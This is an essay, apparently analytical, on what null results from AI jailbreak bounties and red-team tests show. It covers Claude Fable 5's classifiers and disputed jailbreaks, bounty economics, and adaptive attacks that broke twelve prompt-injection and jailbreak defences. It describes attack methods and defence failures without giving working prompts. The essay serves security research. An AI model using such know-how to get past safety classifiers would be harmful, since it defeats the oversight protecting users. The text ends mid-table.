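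Participants in the demonstration averaged nearly 900 chat exchanges and 11 hours each, compared with three emails per sender in HackMyClaw. An automated grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, which Anthropic considered better feedback than a real criminal would get. The classifiers also stayed fixed all week, while in real use Anthropic could have updated them after spotting an attack. In these respects, the system faced a harder test than it would in real use. The participants may still have been less persistent than a motivated adversary. Anthropic later reported that government testers' automated system had produced a universal jailbreak.

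The prototype that survived the bounty refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic's updated version raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and did about as well in automated tests. But the bounty's null result applies to the prototype, and a company that loosens its safeguards to make them usable can't assume that the result still holds.

### Claude Fable 5 and what counts as a break

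By 2026, the definition of a break had consequences for a whole product. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had considered a model of this class so disruptive that it let only a handful of organisations use it. A new set of classifiers made the public release possible. When they flag a request, such as one about a cyberattack, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

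Anthropic said at the launch that an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. By the rule of three, the chance of testers like these finding one was at most about 0.3% per hour. At that upper limit, they would have an 11% chance of finding one in 40 hours of similar work and a 78% chance in 500. Anthropic's claim in the system card was modest enough to be consistent with these figures. It expected the cyber safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but did not expect them to be perfect.

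The same document contains findings from the UK AI Security Institute that look much less like a null result. Within a few hours of getting access, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a longer attack, but could not reliably get it to complete one. The Institute called these results interim and cautioned that the time taken did not measure how the safeguards compare with others.

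Within about two days of the launch, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaks, publicly claimed that Fable 5 had provided useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and other topics. Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. In the company's view, a true jailbreak must get past the classifiers and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Anthropic said that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It was better placed to check which model had answered because it has the logs. Outsiders had only screenshots and the company's word, so they could not easily settle the matter.

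A different finding had much larger effects. It led the US government to impose export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding a narrow potential jailbreak and said that recalling models on such grounds would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Quartz (2026) reported that thousands of hours of pre-launch testing, by the US government among others, had found no universal jailbreak, but nobody had claimed that the finding behind the controls was universal.

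According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, read the report at Anthropic's request and said she was not paid for it. In her account, which Willison (2026) quotes in *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"*, the model refused to review code for security problems but then agreed to fix it. She considered this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass.

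The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had argued that the reported technique was barely a break, but it still added a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests.

0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 11 of them worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The decline suggests real improvement, although part of it may reflect fixes for those particular techniques. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or the criterion for success, and the shutdown cut the testing short. He also blames the shutdown on Pliny's jailbreak, whereas Anthropic, which reviewed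 the evidence with the government, traces it to the Amazon report.

These results for Fable 5 are all compatible, because each row of the table uses a different definition:

| Who attacked | What counted as a break | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty participants | A universal jailbreak | None in over 1,000 hours |
| UK AI Security Institute | Answers to single questions about cyberattacks | Achieved within a few hours |
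| UK AI Security Institute | Reliable completion of long cyberattack tasks | Not achieved after about two more days |
| Pliny the Liberator | Useful information on sensitive topics | Claimed within about two days; Anthropic disputed it |
| Amazon researchers | Identifying vulnerabilities despite the safeguards | Achieved, with one demonstration of an exploit |
| 0DIN | Success of a jailbreak already in its catalogue | 11 on the first day |

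Even the definition of a "universal" jailbreak varies between tests. The 2025 bounty required answers to all ten questions, so someone who got nine would have counted as a failure. In its July test, FAR.AI required answers to more than three quarters of the requests in a domain, and estimated that a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would probably cost over $14,000.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores CJS-0 regardless of the other three factors. Based on Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would presumably score CJS-0 or close to it.

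The scale should make disputes like the one in June easier to settle, but it is a poor measure of robustness over time. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find a software flaw called Log4Shell. In December 2021, before any tool could detect the flaw, such a jailbreak would have been serious. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The count of serious jailbreaks can therefore fall because other companies' tools improved, even if the safeguards are no harder to get past. Anthropic also has an interest in defining a break narrowly, while companies that sell jailbreak scanning have an interest in defining it broadly. A developer who publishes a null result should at least report the lesser bypasses with it.

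### A weakness that strong play did not expose

Everyone in these tests was at least trying to break something. Ordinary strong play had not exposed a serious weakness in KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for one by training a second program solely to beat KataGo, as they describe in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the strategy and won 14 out of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help.

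Suppose KataGo had played ten million ordinary games (an invented figure) without anyone exploiting the weakness. The rule of three would put an upper bound of 0.00003% on the chance of an exploit per game. That bound would be accurate for opponents who play normal Go, but it would not apply to an opponent who knows the weakness. Strong players had no reason to steer into the positions where KataGo fails, because the necessary moves would lose to a competent opponent.

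Expert programmers who use an AI agent all day are in a similar position to those Go players. The researchers did have an advantage that attackers of a commercial model often lack, because KataGo is freely available and they could play against it as often as they liked. Later work at FAR.AI tested three kinds of defence for Go programs, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

### Claims that no test can refute

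Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that although one successful attack proves a system is insecure, no observation can prove it is secure, because the next attack might work. By this argument, neither thousands of emails nor years of expert play would be enough. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that a system is insecure, or the claim that it needs a particular safeguard to be secure. Refuting the second claim would require a system that lacks the safeguard and is known to be secure.

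Herley worried that safeguards pile up in security advice and mistakes stay in place, because new attacks can justify adding a safeguard but no observation can justify removing one. Fable 5's new classifier may be an example. Another jailbreak would be a reason to make it stricter, but a year without one would not prove that it is stricter than necessary, because attackers might have lost interest or failed to look in the right place. Meanwhile, the harmless requests it blocks are easy to observe.

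This argument applies to unqualified claims that a system is secure or insecure, but a claim that specifies how much effort a break would take can fail a test. Suppose someone had claimed that people like the 2025 bounty's participants would need 500 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. If that were true, they should have found about six in 3,000 hours, and with a constant rate of discovery the chance of finding none would be 0.25%. The null result is therefore strong evidence against that claim, though it is no evidence against the claim that someone could break the prototype.

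### How to state a null result

It follows that a null result should come with enough detail for a reader to see which claims it refutes.

1. Define a break before the test starts and name who or what will judge it. Report partial and disputed successes separately, so that a reader with a broader definition can recount.
2. Show that the test could have detected a break. A developer can run the same attacks on a weaker system, and can check the grader by hand. In Anthropic's 2025 demonstration, the automated grader refused to grade about 10% of submissions on one question.
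3. Show that the system was still doing its job, for example by mixing legitimate requests with the attacks and reporting how many it handled properly.
4. Give the upper bound per person as well as per attempt. If people worked in teams or copied each other, count the teams or the distinct ideas as well.
5. Describe the effort, including the hours and attempts per person, the prize, and what feedback people received. If some participants had a record of successful attacks, calculate a separate bound for them, even if it is embarrassingly wide.
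6. List anything that changed during the test, such as restarts, updates or a system that began ignoring its input.
7. List the kinds of attack that the rules excluded.

A statement of the HackMyClaw result might read as follows. About 2,000 people sent an average of three emails each, mostly without getting a reply, and none obtained the secrets. If they acted independently, the chance that another such person would succeed under the same conditions is below 0.15%, with 95% confidence. The agent skipped an unknown number of emails and had recorded in its memory that a contest was probably under way. The rules banned attacks on the server and any route other than email. Nobody measured the senders' skill or the agent's usefulness, so the result gives no upper bound on the chance that an expert, or anyone who could correspond with the agent for a week, would succeed.

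## Setting a bounty so that its results say something

A participant could win at most $1,000 from HackMyClaw and at most $15,000 from Anthropic's 2025 classifier bounty. A larger unclaimed prize may be better evidence of a robust system, depending on how many people it persuades to look for flaws and whether they report what they find.

### Putting limits on the cost to break

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed that software companies use bounties to measure the cost to break their products. He thought companies had little reason to invest in security because buyers could not tell a secure product from an insecure one. Knowing the cost to break would help because buyers could compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. In his example, a system that costs at least $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief who wants money, unless the thief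 can reuse the attack on ten or more victims. Reuse is a serious exception for AI systems because one jailbreak may work for everyone who learns of it.

A company can find an upper limit on the cost to break a rival's product by offering a reward to the first person who reports a flaw in it with a working exploit. If somebody sells the company that exploit for, say, $5,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same amount, so the cost to break is at most $5,000.

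The company can set a lower limit on the cost of finding a new flaw in its own product by offering a standing reward for each one, fixing every flaw reported, and waiting until the reports stop. In theory, anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would already have done so. If this limit is above the rival's upper limit, the company has shown that its product is more secure, at least until the rival fixes the flaw. Schechter wanted a trusted third party to confirm the purchase without telling the rival what the flaw was.

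A company can overpay if it sets a fixed reward too high, so Schechter suggested starting low and raising it. Suppose finding a flaw would cost one tester $8,000, a second $15,000 and a third $40,000. The first would like to wait for a larger reward, but has to claim it before it passes $15,000, when the second would step in. The company pays between $8,000 and $15,000 and gets a fairly good estimate of the cost to break.

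One sale is enough to establish the upper limit. FAR.AI's $58 jailbreak for Grok 4.5 is similar evidence, although FAR.AI found it itself rather than buying it. A low price can still be misleading if the seller was lucky, or spent 200 hours on it for fun and would have accepted any amount. The lower limit is much harder to establish because it depends on nobody coming forward, which can happen for many reasons.

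Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, analysed the proposal as an auction with one buyer and many possible sellers, in which the price rises until somebody accepts it. Unlike most bidders, a bug hunter has to work before knowing whether there is anything to sell, and earns nothing if the search fails. The amount of work required up front keeps people away. Ozment cites a result from auction theory that attracting one more bidder can be worth more than fine-tuning the rules. He therefore recommended starting with a high reward, so that testers would take on the one-off work of learning the product.

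He also recommended that the company commit to a minimum period or a minimum total payout, and place the money with a third party. Otherwise the company could end the bounty early, or have an accomplice report a planted flaw whenever the reward grew too large.

Ozment thought some problems had no full solution. A tester can report a flaw to the company and then sell it to criminals before the fix comes out. Withholding part of the reward if attacks appear would discourage this, but only when the criminals pay less than the amount withheld. A standing reward of $20,000 could also become very expensive after a release, when customers start using the product in ways testers had not tried. And the company would have to pay for reports it used to get free.

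### When a prize is worth pursuing

Suppose a company offers $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, and a hunter expects a 2% chance of finding one in 40 hours. (All the numbers here are invented.) The search is worth 2% of $25,000, or $500, on average. If the hunter could earn $60 an hour elsewhere, the same 40 hours would bring in $2,400. A hunter who cares only about the average payoff won't search.

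If *p* is the chance of success, *R* the prize and *c* the cost of searching, the search pays when *pR* is at least *c*. The break-even prize is therefore

*R* = *c*/*p* = $2,400/0.02 = $120,000

If each further 40 hours has the same 2% chance of success, the hunter's expected cost of finding a jailbreak is also $120,000. So Schechter's reasoning is correct if the hunter's estimate is right, because the $25,000 prize goes unclaimed and the cost to break is above $25,000.

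However, the 2% is only the hunter's guess before starting. If the true chance is 20%, a jailbreak costs only $12,000 to find, but the prize still goes unclaimed because nobody looks. Hunters may even have guessed 2% because nobody had claimed the prize.

Other features of the bounty change the break-even prize too:

| Change to the example | Break-even prize |
|---|---|
| None | $120,000 |
| The company wrongly rejects one in five successful reports | $150,000 |
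| The hunter has a 10% chance of losing an account worth $5,000 | $145,000 |
| The hunter charges $300 an hour but has a 10% chance of success | $120,000 |
| The hunter values the fun and learning at $2,000 | $20,000 |
| AI tools reduce the work to two hours | $6,000 |

A $25,000 bounty attracts the hobbyist but not the professional or the expensive expert. A modest prize may therefore attract mostly people who would have attacked the system for fun. But if a jailbreak is worth $1 million to a motivated adversary, such as a criminal group, a 2% chance of finding one is worth $20,000, which easily justifies 40 hours of work.

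Paying only the first person to succeed can also deter hunters, particularly when they expect the system to be easy to break. Suppose ten hunters each have a 30% chance of succeeding, and each would break even with a prize of $8,000 if no one else were searching. If all ten search, there is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds, so each has slightly less than a 10% chance of being first, and the break-even prize rises to about $24,700. Paying for every distinct jailbreak reduces this problem.

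The lower limit also fails if somebody else pays more. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) notes that brokers who buy software exploits tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounty programmes, though for a much narrower range of flaws. Ozment accepted that a company would never hear about a flaw that was worth more to criminals than the reward the company offered.

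### How hunters respond to larger rewards

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied what happened when Google raised its rewards in July 2024. The maximum for flaws in its most sensitive systems, which it calls Tier 0, went from $31,337 to $101,010. The maximum for the lowest tier did not change. The researchers compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after, using 957 flaws reported by 487 people. For comparison, they used two Google programmes whose rewards had stayed much the same.

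They measured the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. The Tier 0 counts below are calculated from the shares and changes they published.

| Type of flaw | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in average reward | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
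| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptionally good report | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | 0.3 | 3.3 | about 124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

Overall, hunters responded weakly to higher rewards. An elasticity of 0.21 means that doubling the average reward brings in about a fifth more flaws. Sridhar and Ng had found a similar median elasticity, between 0.1 and 0.2, for HackerOne programmes and concluded that hackers' main motives were not financial.

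The Tier 0 result is more useful for interpreting a low number of reports. Hunters reported about six Tier 0 flaws in the 18 months before the increase and about 20 in the six months after it. The researchers knew of no major change in the software, so most of the 20 had probably been there for some time. Before July 2024, an outsider could easily have taken the low count as a sign that Google's most sensitive systems were nearly free of flaws that hunters could find.

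The exact elasticities are much less certain. Tier 0 had only six flaws in the earlier period, so its interval is very wide. The average reward also depends on what people submit: it rose by 76% in the comparison programmes even though their price lists barely changed. When the researchers left out flaws in Google's cloud products, the overall increase disappeared, but the increase in high-value flaws remained. They also could not rule out that something else changed in the same months.

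The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a small group of them was unusually productive, and experienced hunters turned to more valuable targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that professional hunters look for the highest payouts, while "incidental" hunters report what they happen to find and need only enough money to make writing the report worthwhile. If that is right, a larger prize improves a test mainly by changing who searches and where, which a count of participants would not reveal.

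Reputation and learning also attract people. Ozment recommended publicly crediting the tester's pseudonym when a fix comes out, so that testers could later use the credit to find a job. Gray Swan's contest platform offers training certificates and invites its best performers to work on real tests. These rewards cost little, but a company loses much of their benefit if it forbids testers from discussing what they found.

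### What AI companies pay for

AI companies run two kinds of bounty that are easy to confuse. One pays for ordinary software flaws, such as a way into other people's accounts, and the other pays for jailbreaks or prompt injections, which make the model itself misbehave. A large reward for software flaws is almost no evidence of how well the model resists jailbreaks or prompt injections.

OpenAI's increase in November 2026 was for software flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI also added bonuses for good reports, a five-tier loyalty scheme, and short campaigns with separate bonuses for newly launched features. The campaigns may help counter hunters' drift towards newer targets, but loyalty bonuses make it harder to tell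 whether a trend comes from the price or from a change in who takes part.

The terms for jailbreaks are quite different. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe them from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks as an independent researcher, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. The table combines their account with Pogorelec's and with Kahn's (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

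| Programme | What it covers | Reward | Entry and secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Software flaws | Up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product; up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, or $172,000 with bonuses | Independent researchers, whom OpenAI encourages to disclose responsibly |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Jailbreaks that give help with biological weapons | A bounty, if OpenAI's own graders accept the jailbreak | Accepted applicants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, outputs and findings |
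| Anthropic's HackerOne programme | Jailbreaks that give help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | A bounty, if Anthropic's own graders accept the jailbreak | Accepted applicants, who need consent to disclose even jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak channel | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 for cyberattacks | None | Anyone; no non-disclosure agreement; they may publish after agreeing the timing, and tell other companies |
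| Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Black | Hidden instructions that hijack AI agents | $300,000 in total | Public contest; a person must direct each AI agent that takes part |

Applicants to the biology bounties can't see the companies' grading rubric. This makes it hard to estimate the chance of payment, and a hunter who expects a dispute will demand a larger prize. Companies impose these restrictions because a working jailbreak for biological weapons could do great harm before they fix it. But the restrictions also reduce the number of people searching, so a lack of successful submissions is weaker evidence of robustness than it would be in an open programme with the same prize.

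Gray Swan's contest ran until 2 November, with new scenarios every week and money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The prize fund was Gray Swan's largest yet, but its Discord server had about 15,000 members. If they had all taken part, the average prize would have been $20, so interest must have mattered more than money for most of them.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to attack leading models has shrunk because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson said the community would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked to keep it engaged. A prize that was large enough in 2024 may therefore attract too few capable people now, so a fall in successful attacks could be due to fewer capable attackers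 as well as better models.

### Why people who find a jailbreak may not report it

Even a generous bounty produces no evidence about jailbreaks if its rules exclude them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across disciplines and that users should report them inside the product. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could flag a bad response but could not describe the method that produced it.

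In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak and included evidence that the model had given detailed instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. People who expect that response have little reason to write a careful report, and may instead post the jailbreak on social media or keep it to themselves.

Searching carries risks too. Trying to get harmful output breaks the companies' usage policies, and the "safe harbour" promises that protect security researchers from legal action may not cover jailbreaks. Companies also ban users they catch making malicious requests, and someone who depends on the account for work could lose more than the prize is worth. In the invented example, a 10% chance of losing an account worth $5,000 is an expected loss of $500, which cancels out the expected value of the $25,000 prize. A ban also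 stops persistent attackers early, so they appear in the logs as people who tried and stopped.

Non-disclosure agreements deter some of the people a bounty most needs. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, one Hacker News user wrote that the work was "very much within my areas of interest" but that signing was "a lot to ask". Barton-Cooper and Gleave think such agreements do more for the companies' reputations than for public safety. They propose that an independent organisation receive and grade reports, alert every affected company, and allow publication after a fix. Schechter and Ozment wanted a similar trusted third party. Gleave's organisation tests models for many of these companies and could benefit from more open reporting, but most of the terms the pair criticise appear in the programmes' public rules.

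A lack of reports is weaker evidence of robustness when some people who find jailbreaks don't report them. If nobody reports a jailbreak, and everyone who found one would have reported it, the 95% upper limit on the expected number found is about three. If only 30% would have reported it (a figure invented for illustration), the limit rises to about ten. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by searching for jailbreaks published elsewhere and asking the people who published them why they did not use the bounty.

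### What happened when reports became cheap

Before AI tools, writing a convincing bug bounty report took hours, so even a bad report meant that somebody had made an effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI-written report costs $1 to produce and one in 200 earns $500. Each report then earns $2.50 on average, so it pays to send as many as possible. If a reviewer spends half an hour on each at $100 an hour, the company pays $10,000 in reviewing costs for every $500 reward.

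The free data-transfer tool curl runs on billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the bounty had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019, for just over $100,000. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 because, according to its explanation in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the reward had encouraged people to invent flaws.

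By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate even though the reward had been removed, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). About 15% to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, a return to the rate before the AI boom. In etn.se's *New problem*, Stenberg attributes the better quality mainly to better tools. Ending the bounty may have helped by removing the reason to invent flaws, but he notes that many other projects saw the same improvement. Searching for flaws had become easier, which evidently affected the number of reports more than the loss of the reward did.

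Public attention also affected how many flaws researchers found. In May 2026, Stenberg announced that Anthropic's Mythos model had found a single vulnerability in curl. According to AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security tools, his post set off a wave of research that eventually led to a release fixing 18 vulnerabilities, the most ever for curl. Curl therefore still had many flaws left after Mythos found only one. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg later credited AISLE's engineers with 35 published vulnerabilities over about a year.

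Curl received about ten reports a day during one especially busy week in October, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. Every recent report had involved AI to some extent, he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026), but made-up ones had practically disappeared since the spring. The team decided to handle all but the most serious reports in public so that outsiders could help assess them. Over 90% of submissions in the last few years had not been serious enough to be kept private under the new rule, Stenberg wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026).

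Programmes that still paid changed their rules. In July, GitHub (2026) set lower rewards for the public than for an invited group of proven hunters:

| Severity | Public reward | Invited hunters' reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Testers qualify for the invited group with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. People without a track record on HackerOne can make up to four submissions while they establish one. These rules are a sensible way to reduce the number of poor reports, but they make a lack of reports from the public programme weaker evidence of robustness, since a capable newcomer now has less to gain and fewer tries. Schechter had considered a simpler filter, charging testers the cost of processing each report.

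Google went further and stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source programme on 1 October. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*), and expects to give an update in early 2027. Google's programme was one of the two that Wang and colleagues had used for comparison, so anyone extending their data past October would see reports drop to almost nothing for a reason unrelated to the software. The Internet Bug Bounty, which funded rewards for several open-source projects, also paused, so Node.js, a widely used platform for running web applications, stopped paying for flaws (Slashdot, *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*). Hunters who have seen this may reasonably doubt that the next prize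 will still exist when they finish searching.

Google's complaint about invalid reports seems to contradict Stenberg's view that such reports are mostly accurate. The difference may be due to money, since Google was still paying up to $31,337 and curl nothing. It may also be due to what each counts as valid. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. So 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but 89% were invalid if only vulnerabilities count.

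The same batch therefore contained 45 vulnerabilities according to Anthropic and five according to the curl team. The team had also recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so it might have confirmed more a year earlier. Such a change can lower the count of confirmed flaws even if the code and the hunters stay the same.

A flood of reports can also hide changes in effort. As an invented example, suppose a team can assess 100 reports a month, of which 15% are genuine. It will confirm about 15 flaws a month whether 150 reports arrive or 600, with the rest waiting in a queue, so the count depends on how fast the team works. Hundreds of people running similar tools may also duplicate one another's searches. Their failure to find anything new suggests that few flaws remain within reach of those tools, but it is weak evidence of what a skilled person would find with a different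 approach.

### How much failed effort a lower limit needs

The size of a prize and the number of reports don't show how hard people searched, so a developer who wants to treat a lack of reports as evidence has to record how much work went into the search. If the hazard is constant, meaning each additional dollar of work has the same chance of finding a flaw, the rule of three applies to money. When hunters find nothing, the developer can then say with 95% confidence that the average cost of finding a flaw is at least about a third of what the search cost. Supporting a lower limit of $120,000 would take about $360,000 worth of unsuccessful work, or 6,000 hours at the invented wage of $60 an hour.

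The same rule applies to finished bounties. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 classifier bounty spent over 3,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. At $60 an hour, their work was worth $180,000, which supports a lower limit of about $60,000 on the cost of finding one for people like them, or four times the largest prize. The recorded hours are better evidence than the prize because many participants evidently worked more than the money alone would justify. But if only 30% of those who succeeded would have reported it, the limit falls to about $18,000.

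A developer who cannot rely on enthusiasm can pay people for their time and add a prize for success. Paying twenty hunters $60 an hour for 40 hours each would cost $48,000. If they found nothing, the result would support a lower limit of only $16,000, but the developer would know that the search took place. The prize is still useful because, without it, people paid by the hour have little reason to try hard or to hand over a jailbreak that is worth more elsewhere.

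A bounty's terms can make its record of effort more trustworthy. Hunters should register, log all their hours, including unproductive ones, and use accounts that the company has promised not to ban. An outside judge should grade submissions against a rubric that hunters have seen, and the prize money should already be in escrow. The company should let hunters publish a general account after a fix, and should pay for each distinct jailbreak so that hunters don't give up when they hear that someone else was first. If it raises the prize in steps, it should report the hours worked at each step, because raising the prize from $25,000 to $120,000 does not raise the lower limit if it attracts no more work.

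## Testing with attackers that do not tire

A company that pays hunters by the hour can record their hours, but not whether they worked as hard in the last hour as in the first. An automated attacker, usually a language model that writes attacks and revises them after seeing the target's replies, works the same way on its thousandth attempt as on its first. The tester can fix the number of attempts in advance, log every one, and repeat the test on the next version of the system, knowing that boredom can't explain any drop in successful attacks.

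Repetition also shows how much of a result is luck. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 runs in which AI models tried to break into the same vulnerable system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%. With 100 runs, the 56% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, whereas a single run would have shown only success or failure. A human expert could not attack the same system 100 times without remembering earlier attempts. GPT-4o-mini was less reliable but took 98 different routes in 100 runs, so it may suit a tester who wants to find weaknesses rather than track a trend.

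Automated tests still depend on human choices. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports 22,500 attacks on five open models in which only the written instructions changed, while the attacking model and its algorithm stayed fixed. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm and less often when they defined it. Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm both worked better than those in between. A developer who rewrites the instructions between two tests could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a change in the system.

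Small differences in code can also change the results. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 published jailbreaks. Their average success rate was within 0.3 percentage points of the published average, but individual results ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher. For five of the jailbreaks, access to the original code raised the average success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%. A developer can repeat a test a year later only if it has kept the exact instructions, code and settings.

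### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The cheapest automated test replays a fixed list of known attacks, and it is also the easiest to pass. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero after testing with fixed lists or weak general-purpose attacks. The re-test team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks and plenty of computing power.

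The attacks broke all 12 defences, most with success rates above 90%. Prompt injection succeeded 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign, compared with the 2% its developers had reported. RPO, Circuit Breakers and StruQ failed in 98% to 100% of cases. Data Sentinel, a detector whose developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, failed every time.

For seven of the defences, the researchers also compared a fixed attack with an automated search that could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The table shows the share of scenarios broken on two of the models they tested.

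| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
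| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even when the model had no added defence, so any of these products could have scored perfectly against it without contributing anything. Some of them did help under the adaptive search. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text to distinguish it from real instructions, reduced the success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, though it made almost no difference on Gemini.

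Some defences made Gemini much less useful. With PIGuard or Protect AI, it completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence.

These rates don't rank the 12 defences, because the researchers used different benchmarks and chose the attack they thought would work best on each defence. They were testing whether a defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. The search results give some idea of the effort. In the scenarios the search broke, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. That range excludes the scenarios that survived all 800 queries.

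The search also succeeded more often with knowledge of how the defence worked. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, its success rate rose from 76% to 95%.

### People and software on the same scenarios

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The top scorer won $8,000, and $200 went to whoever found the shortest successful attack on each challenge. Participants beat every challenge. They could watch the agent's actions live, but nobody told them that some challenges had a defence.

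The success rates per submission are much harder to interpret. The published results compare models on the same task with and without a defence, and in 17 of the 30 comparisons the success rate was higher with the defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, it rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with Spotlighting. People may have reused attacks that had worked on the undefended version, or different people may have attempted the two versions. The defence itself probably didn't help the attackers. The prize for short attacks also gave people a reason to keep submitting after they had succeeded.

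The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common:

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
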